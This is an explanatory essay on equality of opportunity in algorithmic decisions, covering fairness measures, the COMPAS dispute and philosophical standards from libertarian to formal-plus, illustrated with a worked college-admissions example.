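# Equality of Opportunity in Algorithmic Decisions: Judging Group Differences and the Use of Sensitive Features

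## Group differences in automated decisions: the problem and a worked example

Banks, employers, universities and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a university place or bail. Members of one group, such as women or an ethnic minority, usually get favourable decisions at a lower rate than members of another, even when nobody wrote a rule about sex or race. Algorithmic fairness, a field that draws on computer science, philosophy and law, studies when such differences are unfair and what to do about them.

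Many arguments about group differences in automated decisions appeal to equality of opportunity, the ideal that unequal results are unacceptable if they stem from factors that should not count. People who share this ideal can disagree about which factors those are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* gives the example of a university admissions committee whose members all support equality of opportunity. One member thinks it is enough that no applicant's race or sex counts against them. Another would also end the preference for relatives of former students. Others want the committee to allow for the social disadvantages that left some candidates less qualified. A committee can leave this disagreement unresolved and decide case by case, but whoever sets up a model has to settle it beforehand because the model applies one rule to every applicant.

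### From features to a decision

A model of this kind is trained on records of past cases. Each record contains a person's features and a label. Features are the facts known about the person at the time of the decision, such as test marks, income or years in a job. The label is the recorded result that the model learns to predict, such as finishing a course or repaying a loan. It is 1 if the result occurred, which is called the positive label, and 0 if it did not.

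From these records a learning algorithm works out a score for each combination of features. The ideal score is the share of people with those features who have the positive label:

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here X stands for the features, Y for the label, and the upright bar means "among people with". *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, likens this score to a statistical lookup table in which each row lists a combination of features and how often people with those features had the positive label. Each new feature multiplies the number of combinations, so real data can't fill every row, and learning algorithms approximate the table instead. Even a perfect table would describe sets of people rather than individuals. A score of 0.8 means that 80 in every 100 people with that score have the positive label, but it doesn't identify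 which 80.

Decision-makers usually turn the score into a decision by setting a threshold and accepting everyone who scores above it. If accepting a person who then fails is as bad as turning away a person who would have succeeded, the best threshold is one half, but most decision-makers do not weigh the two mistakes equally. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the example of American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required 620 for their better loans, and in the 2003 data people with that score had an 82% chance of keeping up payments on every account over the next 18 to 24 months. For a lender who breaks even at that score, a loan to someone who defaults costs about four and a half times as much as refusing someone who would have paid. Where places are limited, the decision-maker instead accepts people from the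 highest score down until the places run out.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the positive label. A sensitive feature is a characteristic, such as sex, race or disability, whose use in decisions is morally or legally contested. *Relative notions of fairness*, in the same textbook, discusses why sex and race raise concerns that left-handedness does not. A single employer that rejects left-handed applicants has an arbitrary and probably foolish policy, but if employers, lenders and schools all rejected them, handedness would shape a person's standing throughout society, as race and sex have done, and would deserve the same concern. Removing a sensitive feature from the data does not remove its influence, because many innocent-looking features can together reveal it.

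### A course with 350 places

Suppose a course has 350 places and 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The college has one feature, an entrance test that sorts applicants into three bands, and the label is whether an applicant finishes the course. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) illustrates its mathematics with a similar case, in which the feature is an admission test, the label is completion of a degree, and the groups are defined by gender.

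| Test band | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Share who would finish | Would finish, A | Would finish, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 250 | 100 | 80% | 200 | 80 |
| Middle | 150 | 150 | 60% | 90 | 90 |
| Low | 100 | 250 | 20% | 20 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 500 | | 310 | 220 |

The base rates are therefore 62% in A and 44% in B. The last two columns show how rejected applicants would have done, which a real college would not know.

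Applicants from A and B in the same test band are equally likely to finish, so once the college knows an applicant's band, knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction. Statisticians call the scores calibrated by group if each band's score also equals the share of its applicants who finish (0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 here).

The obvious rule is to admit everyone in the high band, which contains exactly 350 people, one for each place. The college can apply this rule without knowing anyone's group. Of those admitted, 280 would finish. This is the highest expected number for 350 places, because each place moved from a high-band to a middle-band applicant lowers that number by 0.2. The rule admits 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

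### Four statistical measures

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to check such a rule for fairness, and most are variations on a few. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the college admits the person, Y = 1 means the person would finish, and G is the person's group.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity or independence, holds when the rule selects each group at the same rate:

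P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Hardt and colleagues object to this measure partly because its formula does not include the label. The college could admit 175 people from each group, choosing A's from the high band and B's by lottery. The selection rates would match, but about 80% of those admitted from A would finish, compared with 44% of those from B, so the way the college selected students would have given group B a bad record.

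Equalised odds, or separation, brings the label in. It holds when, among people with the same label, the rule selects each group at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1 the formula compares true positive rates, the share of would-be finishers who get in. With y = 0 it compares false positive rates, the share of would-be dropouts who get in.

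Equal true positive rates is the half of equalised odds that concerns people with the positive label:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

We single out this half because a refusal does the most harm, or at least the clearest wrong, to people who would have made good use of the place.

Predictive parity turns the comparison round. It starts from the decision and looks at how people then turn out:

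P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it by this formula alone, which covers only people on one side of the threshold. Benger and Ligett also require the matching equality among the rejected, with D = 0 in place of D = 1. This fuller version is the binary form of what textbooks call sufficiency. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, still sorts the main group measures into the families of independence, separation and sufficiency.

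Applied to the course, the rule of admitting the high band gives these figures:

| Comparison | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, out of all applicants | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Admitted, out of those who would finish | 200 of 310 (65%) | 80 of 220 (36%) |
| Admitted, out of those who would drop out | 50 of 190 (26%) | 20 of 280 (7%) |
| Would finish, out of those admitted | 200 of 250 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
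| Would finish, out of those rejected | 110 of 250 (44%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |

Only the fourth row matches. The rule fails statistical parity because the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.4, well below the minimum of 0.8 used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. It fails both halves of equalised odds because would-be finishers and would-be dropouts are both more likely to be admitted if they belong to A. Predictive parity holds among the admitted but not among the rejected.

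That last failure occurs even though the test is equally accurate for both groups, because the rejected applicants come from two bands in different proportions. Among them, 250 of the 400 from B are low scorers, compared with only 100 of the 250 from A, so the groups' average prospects differ even though their prospects within each band are the same. The admitted applicants show no such difference only because they all come from one band. If the course had had 650 places and had taken the middle band as well, 72.5% of the admitted members of A would have finished, compared with 68% of the admitted members of B. Benger and Ligett stress the general point that a score can be perfectly calibrated in every group and still yield decisions that violate predictive parity.

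The table shows equal predictive value alongside unequal error rates, the pattern that made these measures famous. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found both claims correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and when base rates differ, a fallible tool with predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates. The positive label in COMPAS is reoffending, so a false positive is a person wrongly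 rated high-risk, whereas in the course example it is a person who gets a place and drops out.

### The name "equality of opportunity"

Hardt and colleagues called equal true positive rates "equal opportunity" and put "equality of opportunity" in their paper's title. Their idea was that people who would pay back a loan should have an equal opportunity to get one. The name is still used, and it causes confusion because the philosophical ideal is much broader than the measure.

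Equality of opportunity is much wider than the 2016 measure. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) takes three domains of it from the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin. The first is a single decision point, such as an admissions round. The second is the schooling and other chances that let people build up qualifications before they reach that point. The third is the range of opportunities open to people over a whole life. The paper places the 2016 measure in the first domain, under a doctrine called formal-plus, which aims at a fair contest whose errors do not track group membership. A college could equalise its true positive rates exactly without changing whatever put 250 members of A in the high band and only 100 members of B. On several of the philosophical doctrines, most of the unfairness would lie in the causes of that difference.

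### Is the gap unfair?

A gap of 30 percentage points between two groups of 500 is much too large to be due to chance, although Ferrara found that audits of small subgroups often flag differences that are only noise.

The college can reasonably defend its rule. It admitted the applicants with the best prospects and ignored their group, and a given mark meant the same chance of finishing in both groups. A group B applicant who would have finished can also reasonably complain, because the rule rejected 140 of the 220 such applicants in her group but only 110 of the 310 in group A. Both can appeal to the principle that like cases should be treated alike, because "alike" can mean having the same score or turning out the same way. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this point about the COMPAS dispute.

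More arithmetic on the same figures will not break the tie, and Hardt and colleagues proved a precise version of this claim. They described two worlds. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant record, such as past financial behaviour, with group membership itself or a stand-in for it, such as the language a person speaks at home. That use of group membership looks like profiling. In the other world, the most accurate score uses only wealth, which bears directly on repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would find that score much less objectionable. They then chose the numbers so that label, group and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any measure computed from those three quantities, including all four above, must therefore give the same result for both scores. Hardt and colleagues advised treating a violation as a reason to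 investigate, but treating neither a violation nor its absence as proof.

The course is in the same position. Group B's low marks could come from worse schools, from a test that understates what its members can do, from a different spread of interest in the subject, or from a mixture. The test results would be identical. Whether the gap is unfair depends on which story is true and on what one thinks each story excuses, so a judgement has to work through several questions, and the answer to each constrains the next:

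1. Should the two groups end up with equal shares of the places, or is a difference acceptable if it has the right kind of cause?
2. If causes matter, which doctrine of equality of opportunity says which causes are acceptable?
3. Under that doctrine, which facts about applicants are circumstance, for which nobody should hold them accountable, and which are effort, for which others may hold them accountable? (Effort in this sense is wider than hard work.)
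4. What do the marks and the completion records show? They may reflect ability accurately or distort it, and if the groups really do differ, the origin of the difference may matter.
5. Which statistical measure fits the answers so far?
6. May the college use group membership, or another sensitive feature, in order to satisfy that measure?
7. What will the decision do to the people it affects, and to the applicants who come after them?

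Once someone has picked a measure, the fifth question is a quick calculation, but the choice of measure already assumes answers to the earlier questions. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) derived both equalised odds and statistical parity from a single formula for equality of opportunity, changing only the assumption about what people deserve based on the things they are accountable for. The formula gives equalised odds if everyone with the same label is equally accountable for having it, and statistical parity if everyone deserves the same result whatever their label. A college that adopts equalised odds for the course has therefore assumed that it may hold students accountable for finishing or dropping out. If members of B drop out more often because they have to work nights to pay the fees, that assumption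 is open to challenge, however carefully the college equalises the rates.

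## Choosing between equality of outcome and equality of opportunity

Suppose a course admits 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Equality of outcome is the ideal that people or groups should end up with equal amounts of some good, so its supporters object to this gap whatever caused it. Supporters of equality of opportunity need to know the cause before they can judge the gap. It may be unfair if group B had worse schools, but not if group B is less interested in the subject.

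Philosophers rarely defend equality of outcome between individuals. A college that followed it would have to give the same result to an applicant who had studied for a year and one who had not studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality of opportunity reports that Ronald Dworkin, a leading theorist of equality, thought there was nothing to be said for it. The entry contrasts him with Anne Phillips, who defends equal outcomes between groups as an indicator that individuals had equal opportunities. Two applicants can easily differ in how hard they studied, but there is less reason to expect 500 members of one group to differ on average from 500 members of another, so a large gap in outcomes suggests that something held one group back. Statistical parity can likewise be read as a form of equal opportunity.

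Someone who argues this way still cares about what caused the gap. If a careful inquiry found that the whole gap came from differences in freely formed interests, she would drop her objection, but a supporter of equal outcomes would not.

### Positions and needs

Equality of opportunity fits the course well because applicants compete for scarce places, which the college awards on qualifications. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) describes the more demanding doctrines as giving people real chances to build their qualifications, so that they have a fair chance when they compete.

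Basic health care is different because nobody qualifies for an antibiotic by talent or preparation. On a narrow view, equal opportunity doctrines apply only to goods that people win on merit. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) reads the philosopher John Rawls in roughly this way, taking his principle of fair equality of opportunity to govern access to positions in society but not the distribution of other goods. Much public assistance is not awarded on merit either. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a system built with a county government in Pennsylvania to help distribute rental assistance, which households do not earn by being better qualified than their neighbours.

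Other philosophers use the term more broadly. The Stanford entry discusses Britain's "postcode lottery", in which a patient's address can determine which drugs the National Health Service offers. A critic can call this a failure of equality of opportunity without wanting everyone to receive equal amounts of medicine. She objects that access depends on address when it should depend on need, which has the same role here as qualifications have in admissions.

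The postcode lottery is unfair on both views, but the views can differ when doctors treat everyone strictly according to need and one group still ends up much sicker. On the wide opportunity view, the doctors have allocated treatment fairly, since only need counted. Someone who wants equal outcomes in basic health would ask for more. The boundary between positions and needs is also not firm, because poor health limits which positions a person can compete for. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* accepts that health care might come under fair equality of opportunity for that reason.

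### Equal amounts of what?

"Equal outcome" is a vague goal until someone specifies the good to be equalised, which philosophers call the currency. If the currency is college places, each group gets 175. The college would admit 175 high scorers from A, along with all of B's 100 high scorers and 75 people from its middle band. It could expect 140 students from A and 125 from B to finish, a total of 265, compared with 280 under the original rule.

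If the outcome to be equalized is finishing the course, giving both groups the same number of places leaves B with 15 fewer finishers than A. Each place then moved from a high scorer in A to a middle scorer in B reduces A's finishers by 0.8 and increases B's by 0.6. The groups have about 131 finishers each when A has about 164 places and B has about 186.

The college might also count the harm of dropping out. Suppose finishing is worth 1 to a student and dropping out, with fees to repay, is worth −1. A place is then worth an average of 0.6 to a high scorer, 0.2 to a middle scorer and −0.6 to a low scorer. The equal split of places gives group A a total benefit of 105 and group B 75. The college therefore can't act on a request for "equal outcomes" on the course until it knows which outcome to equalize.

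All these versions equalise groups, whereas *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) starts from individuals. Its egalitarian criterion requires all equally deserving people to have the same utility, or benefit. No rule can achieve that with 350 places if all 1,000 applicants are equally deserving. A lottery would give each of them a 35% chance, but 650 would get no place, and only about 186 of the winners would finish.

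People may also be unequal before anyone allocates anything. In *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) study equality of outcome mathematically, focusing on these initial inequalities. They use "equality of opportunity" to mean equal treatment regardless of starting point, which is much narrower than the philosophical ideal. One of their examples is ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of calls each week. It prioritises the mothers who engage least, so that different groups end up equally engaged.

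A standard test in the theory of fair division asks whether anyone would prefer another person's share to their own, even after ignoring one item in it. Without starting levels, people can always pass this test by taking turns to pick. Boehmer and Kreisel added each person's starting level b to the comparison, so that person i has no complaint against person j if

b_i + u_i(i's share) ≥ b_j + u_i(j's share without one item)

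where u_i is the value that i puts on a set of items. (A person who receives nothing gives others no ground for complaint.) With starting levels, it may be impossible to share out all the items and satisfy everyone. In their example there are four identical items. The poorer person starts at 1 and gains 3 from each item, and the richer person starts at 10 and gains 10 from each.

If they get two each, the poorer person reaches only 7 and complains. If she gets three, she reaches 10 and is content, but the richer person complains because he has 20 and values her share at 21 even with one item removed. Giving her all four makes his complaint stronger. The two disagree about how many items it takes to close the gap, so no division satisfies both. Boehmer and Kreisel also proved that deciding whether a satisfactory division exists is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe no algorithm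 can do it quickly in every case.

They then proved that a quick procedure can always meet a weaker standard. Those who start lowest pick first, and each other person joins once everyone already picking has caught up with that person's starting level. In the example, this gives the poorer person three items and the richer person one. The weaker standard permits some lopsided results. In another of their examples, one person may receive 99 of 100 items while another receives none, although both value every item equally and their starting levels differ by only a fifth of an item's value. The planner must also know everyone's starting level and measure it on a common scale, which is feasible for engagement with a phone service but much harder for the effects of a bad school.

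### The levelling-down objection

The college could also equalise places by admitting 100 people from each group and leaving 150 places empty. Both groups would have a selection rate of 20%, but group A would lose 150 places and group B would gain none. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the basis of the best-known objection to equality of outcome. Moving places from A to B is different, because group B gains the places that group A loses.

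The objection is strongest against strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake and nothing else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, recount an example from Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If only equality mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for two to survive. Most egalitarians reply that they are pluralists, who value welfare as well as equality. A pluralist can accept that the empty places make the college more equal and still condemn the policy, because the loss of welfare matters more.

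Critics answer that the policy is not better in any respect, since nobody benefits from it. Egalitarians can respond that equality often has good effects, such as less stigma or envy. This is a claim about consequences, so anyone making it needs evidence that the effects occur and outweigh the loss.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness software often levels down without anyone choosing this. The software usually searches for the most accurate model whose rates match across groups. Changing the predictions the model is least confident about reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to match the rates is to raise the worse-off group's rate part of the way and lower the better-off group's rate to meet it.

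They illustrate this with an imaginary model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Its developers can flag more borderline Black patients as high-risk, accepting some false alarms in return for fewer missed cancers. At some point further flags would cost too much accuracy, and a gap remains. The software can still close it by removing flags from borderline white patients. Some of those patients will develop cancer that doctors now detect late, and no Black patient is better off. (If scans were scarce, the removed flags might free some for other patients, and the case would be closer to the college's.)

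Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran sample code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Each narrowed the gap by improving the disadvantaged group's rate and worsening the other group's. These results alone do not establish levelling down, because the improvement might have required the worsening. Developers usually report only the difference between groups, so readers cannot tell which groups ended up worse off. The clearest evidence of levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues cite is a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap while lowering the average true positive rate in every group.

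### Maximin, priority and sufficiency

Someone who cares about how groups fare does not have to aim at equality. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, wrote down group versions of three alternatives. Let u_A(r) and u_B(r) be the average benefit to each group under a decision rule r. These averages can cover everyone or only people with an equal claim, such as those who would finish. Equality then requires

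u_A(r) = u_B(r)

Maximin, which Rawls made famous, tells the decision-maker to make the worse-off group as well off as possible:

choose r to maximise min{u_A(r), u_B(r)}

Prioritarians count benefits to both groups but give extra weight, k, to the worse-off one:

choose r to maximise k × min{u_A(r), u_B(r)} + max{u_A(r), u_B(r)}, with k > 1

Sufficientarians want every group to reach a minimum level t and do not object to inequality above it:

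u_A(r) ≥ t and u_B(r) ≥ t

None of the three gives the college a reason to leave a place empty if someone from either group could use it. If the benefit that counts is finishing college, they lead to the following admissions.

| Aim | Places, A | Places, B | Expected finishers, A | Expected finishers, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most finishers, or priority with k below 4/3 | 250 | 100 | 200.0 | 80.0 | 280.0 |
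| Sufficiency, with at least 100 finishers per group | 216 | 134 | 172.8 | 100.4 | 273.2 |
| Maximin, or priority with k above 4/3 | 164 | 186 | 131.2 | 131.6 | 262.8 |

The switch occurs at 4/3 because each place transferred from A to B means 0.8 fewer finishers from A and 0.6 more from B, so the transfer is worthwhile only if a finisher from B counts for at least a third more than one from A. Maximin gives the same split as equality here because B can gain only if A loses. The college still has to choose k or t, and it cannot work out the right value from its admissions data.

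Equality and maximin lead to different decisions when a "favourable" decision can do harm. Baumann and colleagues imagine a new cancer drug with severe side effects for some patients. They score a patient's following year at 0 if the patient is cured without side effects, −0.4 if untreated and −0.8 if the patient suffers side effects. Treatment is worthwhile on average only for patients with a better than 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital treats exactly those patients. Side effects are more likely in the minority group, so the hospital treats a smaller share of that group.

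To reach statistical parity, the hospital would have to treat more minority patients, fewer majority patients, or both. Treating a minority patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would lower that patient's expected utility from −0.4 to −0.56. Refusing to treat a majority patient with an 80% chance would lower it from −0.16 to −0.4. Both groups could therefore end up worse off, including the minority that parity is meant to help. Under maximin, the hospital would keep its rule, since each group already does as well as it can.

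Baumann and colleagues also suggest combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that the better-off group cannot be levelled down. This suits cancer screening, where diagnosing one patient correctly need not prevent a correct diagnosis for another. It would block every transfer of places on the course, because B cannot gain a place unless A loses one. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer minimum rates, such as a lowest acceptable true positive rate for every group. This approach applies sufficiency to a model's performance.

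Each of these aims can reduce the decision-maker's benefit. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) studied the rules with the best trade-offs, where no other rule improves fairness or the decision-maker's benefit without worsening the other. They proved that, if rules may differ by group, every such rule sets a threshold for each group on the chance of success. The result covers equality, maximin, priority and sufficiency, but only when fairness is measured by a single score, so it does not extend to equalised odds, which compares two rates.

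More surprisingly, the best rule sometimes accepts people below the threshold and refuses those above it. In one of their simulations, the decision-maker gains from accepting anyone with a chance of success above a third, but the people accepted benefit on average only if their chance is above a half. The fairness score is the gap in average benefit between two groups. As the gap narrows to 0.18, the threshold for the worse-off group rises from 0.33 to 0.42, which spares some people a decision likely to harm them. Over the same range, the rule eventually accepts everyone in the better-off group, including people almost certain to fail. To narrow the gap further, it starts refusing that group's strongest candidates. These changes to decisions about the better-off group reduce inequality by making that group worse off, so a decision-maker using maximin would have no reason to make them.

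## Applying the libertarian, formal and formal-plus standards

Anyone who judges a gap between groups by its cause has to say which causes are acceptable. The least demanding standards apply only to the contest for places, not to how some applicants became stronger than others. For libertarians, a contest is fair if nobody violates anyone's rights. Supporters of formal equality of opportunity, also called "careers open to talents", want a contest that anyone may enter and that the best qualified win. Joseph Fishkin's "formal-plus" version also requires correcting a test that predictably underestimates one group.

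### The libertarian case for letting owners choose

Libertarians hold that people may do what they like with what they legitimately own, as long as they do not violate other people's rights, for example through force, fraud or theft. Heidari and colleagues apply this view to algorithms. Under this view, an organisation may use all the information it has, including race and gender, to make accurate predictions, short of gross breaches of privacy. Strictly, the features need not be predictive. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on equality of opportunity, describes a landowner who keeps his skilled jobs for white people, men and Christians. Libertarians can call this immoral, but they think nobody may force him to stop.

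The best-known argument for this view comes from Robert Nozick (1974), in *Equality, Envy, Exploitation, Etc*, a chapter of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He observed that we can equalise opportunities either by making things worse for people who have more of them or by making things better for people who have fewer. Improving someone's opportunities takes resources that somebody has to supply. If the suppliers are entitled to those resources, he argued, taking them is wrong even for a good cause, so we may only persuade them to contribute.

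Nozick rejected the argument that an unequal contest is unfair in the way a race is unfair if some runners have pebbles in their shoes. A race has one prize and one judge, whereas in ordinary life many people separately give each other different things, and they usually care about what they will get in return, not about what the other person had to overcome.

Nozick then raised a harder objection himself. An employer often doesn't mind who gets a job so long as the person can do it, so evening up the candidates' chances need not take anything from the employer. The better-placed candidate also blocks the other, who would have got the job without her. Nozick answered with an example from courtship. Suppose the woman who became his wife had turned down another suitor partly because Nozick was cleverer and better looking, advantages he had done nothing to earn. Nozick argued that the rejected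 man would have no legitimate complaint against anyone, let alone a right to make other people pay for cosmetic surgery to even things up.

The example rests on the general claim that a right to equal opportunity would have to be a right to things, such as classrooms and teachers' time, over which particular people already have rights. Nozick concluded that these particular rights "fill the space of rights" and leave no room for a general right to equal opportunity.

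Nozick's suitor is a weak analogy for a college. Supporters of equal opportunity usually apply it to public life, not to friendship or marriage, so they can agree with Nozick about the suitor and still object to a college that refuses Catholics. Nozick could ask why the line between public and private should matter, since in both cases people are deciding what to do with what is theirs. That reply works only if the college belongs to the people making the decision, which is hard to maintain if taxpayers fund it.

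Richard Epstein defends similar rules by their consequences. He argues that employers who turn away good applicants lose money, so competition pushes them towards hiring on merit. He also argues that anti-discrimination law adds costs because charges are easy to make and difficult to prove. Arneson's entry points out that competition can also reward exclusion. If customers refuse to buy goods that women or Jews had a skilled part in making, a firm seeking only profit won't give skilled jobs to either group.

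### Does the libertarian view count as equality of opportunity?

Arneson (2018), in *Four Conceptions of Equal Opportunity*, treats the libertarian view as one version of equal opportunity, and Heidari and colleagues follow him. His encyclopedia entry explains that the view could count as one because people's opportunities are equal, in a minimal sense, if they all face possible employers and trading partners under a system that respects everyone's rights. This rules out the Jim Crow laws of the American South, because a law that bars Black people from skilled jobs also stops willing employers from hiring them.

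Arif Khan and colleagues reject this classification. They argue that equality of opportunity aims to remove arbitrary barriers to success, and that libertarians consider nothing about an applicant arbitrary, so they have no such barriers to remove.

The disagreement is partly about whether the standard governs laws or an owner's choice among applicants. The libertarian view rules out some causes of unequal results when applied to laws, but it does not rule out any reason an owner might have for turning an applicant away. Arif Khan and colleagues therefore have the better case where a college or employer is setting up a model. Nozick himself wrote as a critic of equal opportunity, not as a supporter of a thin version. Arneson's support for the ideal is also lukewarm. He suggests that norms of equal opportunity are sometimes useful means to justice but never desirable in themselves.

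### What formal equality requires

Formal equality requires selectors to let anyone apply for a position, which in practice means advertising it, and to choose the applicants with the best relevant qualifications. Favouring relatives breaks the second requirement, as does choosing by lottery if the selector has an affordable way to tell better candidates from worse ones.

It can be hard to say what makes a qualification relevant. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines a restaurant owner who has no racial prejudice but whose customers do. If a good waiter is one who brings customers back, the customers' racism makes white applicants "better qualified". Arneson's entry tries to exclude such cases by counting only qualities that serve the business's legitimate aims without wrongful discrimination. The same problem arises when the owner chooses the label for a predictive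 model. A model that learns to predict repeat custom will give minority applicants lower scores because customers are prejudiced against them.

Another dispute is whether employers may treat group membership as evidence about an applicant. Suppose an employer knows that workers from one group miss work slightly more often, and saves time by discarding every application from that group. This is called statistical discrimination. Arneson argues that it need not violate formal equality, which doesn't require employers to find the best candidate at any expense. The current entry gives reasons to disagree. If an open competition matters because it gives each applicant a fair chance, this practice is wrong because reliable members of the group are never considered. Even if the only aim is to hire the best person, the employer will miss some of the best people.

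Heidari and colleagues interpret formal equality strictly, equating it with removing the sensitive feature from the data. On this reading, decision-makers may not use race or sex even as evidence of something relevant.

### The warrior society

The most famous objection to formal equality comes from Bernard Williams, in *The Idea of Equality* (1962). He imagined a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, who need to be very strong. At first they all come from a few wealthy families. Reformers then open the position to everyone through a competition, but the wealthy families still provide nearly all the warriors because the poor are too badly fed to be strong. The reformers complain that opportunities are still unequal. The wealthy reply that they exclude people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is just bad luck that the poor are also weak.

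The competition satisfies formal equality because anyone may enter, strength is what the job needs, and the judges measure it correctly. Williams thought the reply of the wealthy was feeble and even cynical, because everyone knows that poverty causes the weakness and that society could do something about it. He concluded that opportunities are unequal if a group does badly because of a disadvantage that social reform could remove. His real example was the examination that British children took at eleven for a place at a grammar school. Children from professional homes did much better than working-class children, and Williams attributed much of the difference to their surroundings. He argued that giving two children the same examination means comparing one shaped by favourable conditions with another shaped by unfavourable but curable ones.

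Defenders of formal equality can agree that the hunger is unjust and still say that the judges should pick the strongest candidates. If the judges pick weaker ones, the society has worse warriors and the poor are still hungry. They see the remedy as feeding the children, which is a job for the government. This argument is good when someone is feeding the children, but much less convincing when the people running the contest also control the food, as the wealthy families in Williams's story may well do.

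It is hard to say that the contest's winners deserve to win, as some of its defenders claim, when those warriors are strong because their parents could afford food. The problem is general, because even people who work hard owe part of their success to talent and upbringing, and nobody can reliably separate that part from the part they can take credit for.

Efficiency is a better defence, since it doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. Strong warriors make everyone in the society safer, rich or poor, and everyone benefits from competent surgeons. But efficiency gives no reason to ignore group membership. If knowing an applicant's race improved the predictions, an efficient selector would use it.

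The best argument for ignoring a sensitive feature such as race is that selectors owe each applicant respect, which means considering them on their own merits. Rejecting people because of their race is likely to wound their self-respect in a way that rejecting them on an odd whim is not, and the same people may be rejected for it repeatedly. But selectors who use test scores also judge people by a group, namely everyone with the same score. A defender can answer that applicants have some influence over their scores and none over their race. This answer is reasonable for a student who chose whether to revise, but not for a child who fails a test of strength because they had too little to eat.

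### Fishkin's correction

Formal equality assumes that the test predicts performance equally well for everyone. Fishkin questioned this assumption in *Bottlenecks* (2014), which Arif Khan and colleagues quote at length. The warrior test might, for example, involve a heavy sword that only wealthy children have practised with, although poor recruits would master it within a month. The test would then underestimate the poor candidates. If no perfectly accurate test is available, Fishkin's formal-plus standard gives "compensatory bonus points" to the group that the test underestimates.

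The bonus is meant to improve predictions, not to make up for past injustice, so formal-plus does nothing for people whom the test measures correctly. In Williams's original story, the wealthy really are stronger. Fishkin stressed that the story is interesting because the children of warriors have had so many advantages that they are the most likely to become the best warriors. A formal-plus judge would therefore accept the result.

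Arif Khan and colleagues describe formal equality as backward-looking, because it rewards the qualifications people have already built up, and formal-plus as forward-looking, because it relies on estimates of how well they will do. Their example is the SAT, an American university entrance test. If expensive preparation raises a student's score by more than it raises the student's ability, the score is a fair record of past performance but a misleading forecast of future performance.

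### The standards applied to the course

The college's original rule, which fills the 350 places with everyone in the high band, meets all three standards. It meets the libertarian standard because the college violates nobody's rights. It meets the formal standard because the marks are relevant and group membership plays no part. It meets Fishkin's formal-plus standard because applicants with the same mark are equally likely to finish, regardless of group, so the test doesn't underestimate either group.

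Arif Khan and colleagues would object to that last verdict, because they translate formal-plus into equal error rates. The college admits 65% of the applicants from A who would finish, but only 36% of those from B. To equalise these rates without adding places, it would have to replace about 53 high scorers from A with middle scorers from B, which would reduce the expected number of finishers by about 11. Fishkin proposed bonus points to "make more accurate predictions". These replacements would work against that aim, since each one swaps an applicant with an 80% chance of finishing for one with a 60% chance. Equal error rates therefore require more than formal-plus does.

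Now suppose that 85% of B's middle band would finish, instead of 60%, and nothing else changes. (B's middle scorers would then finish more often than its high scorers, perhaps because some high scorers leave for better offers.) A college that ignores group membership sees only that 72.5% of the whole middle band would finish. This is still less than the 80% in the high band, so the college keeps its rule and expects 280 finishers. But 72.5% is too high for A's middle scorers and too low for B's.

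If the college admits B's 150 middle scorers first and fills the remaining 200 places with high scorers, it can expect 127.5 of the middle scorers and 160 of the high scorers to finish. The total rises to 287.5. The college can choose the 200 high scorers in several ways.

| Rule | Places, A | Places, B | Expected finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High band only, ignoring group | 250 | 100 | 280 |
| B's middle band, then high scorers from A | 200 | 150 | 287.5 |
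| B's middle band, then a lottery among all high scorers | about 143 | about 207 | 287.5 |
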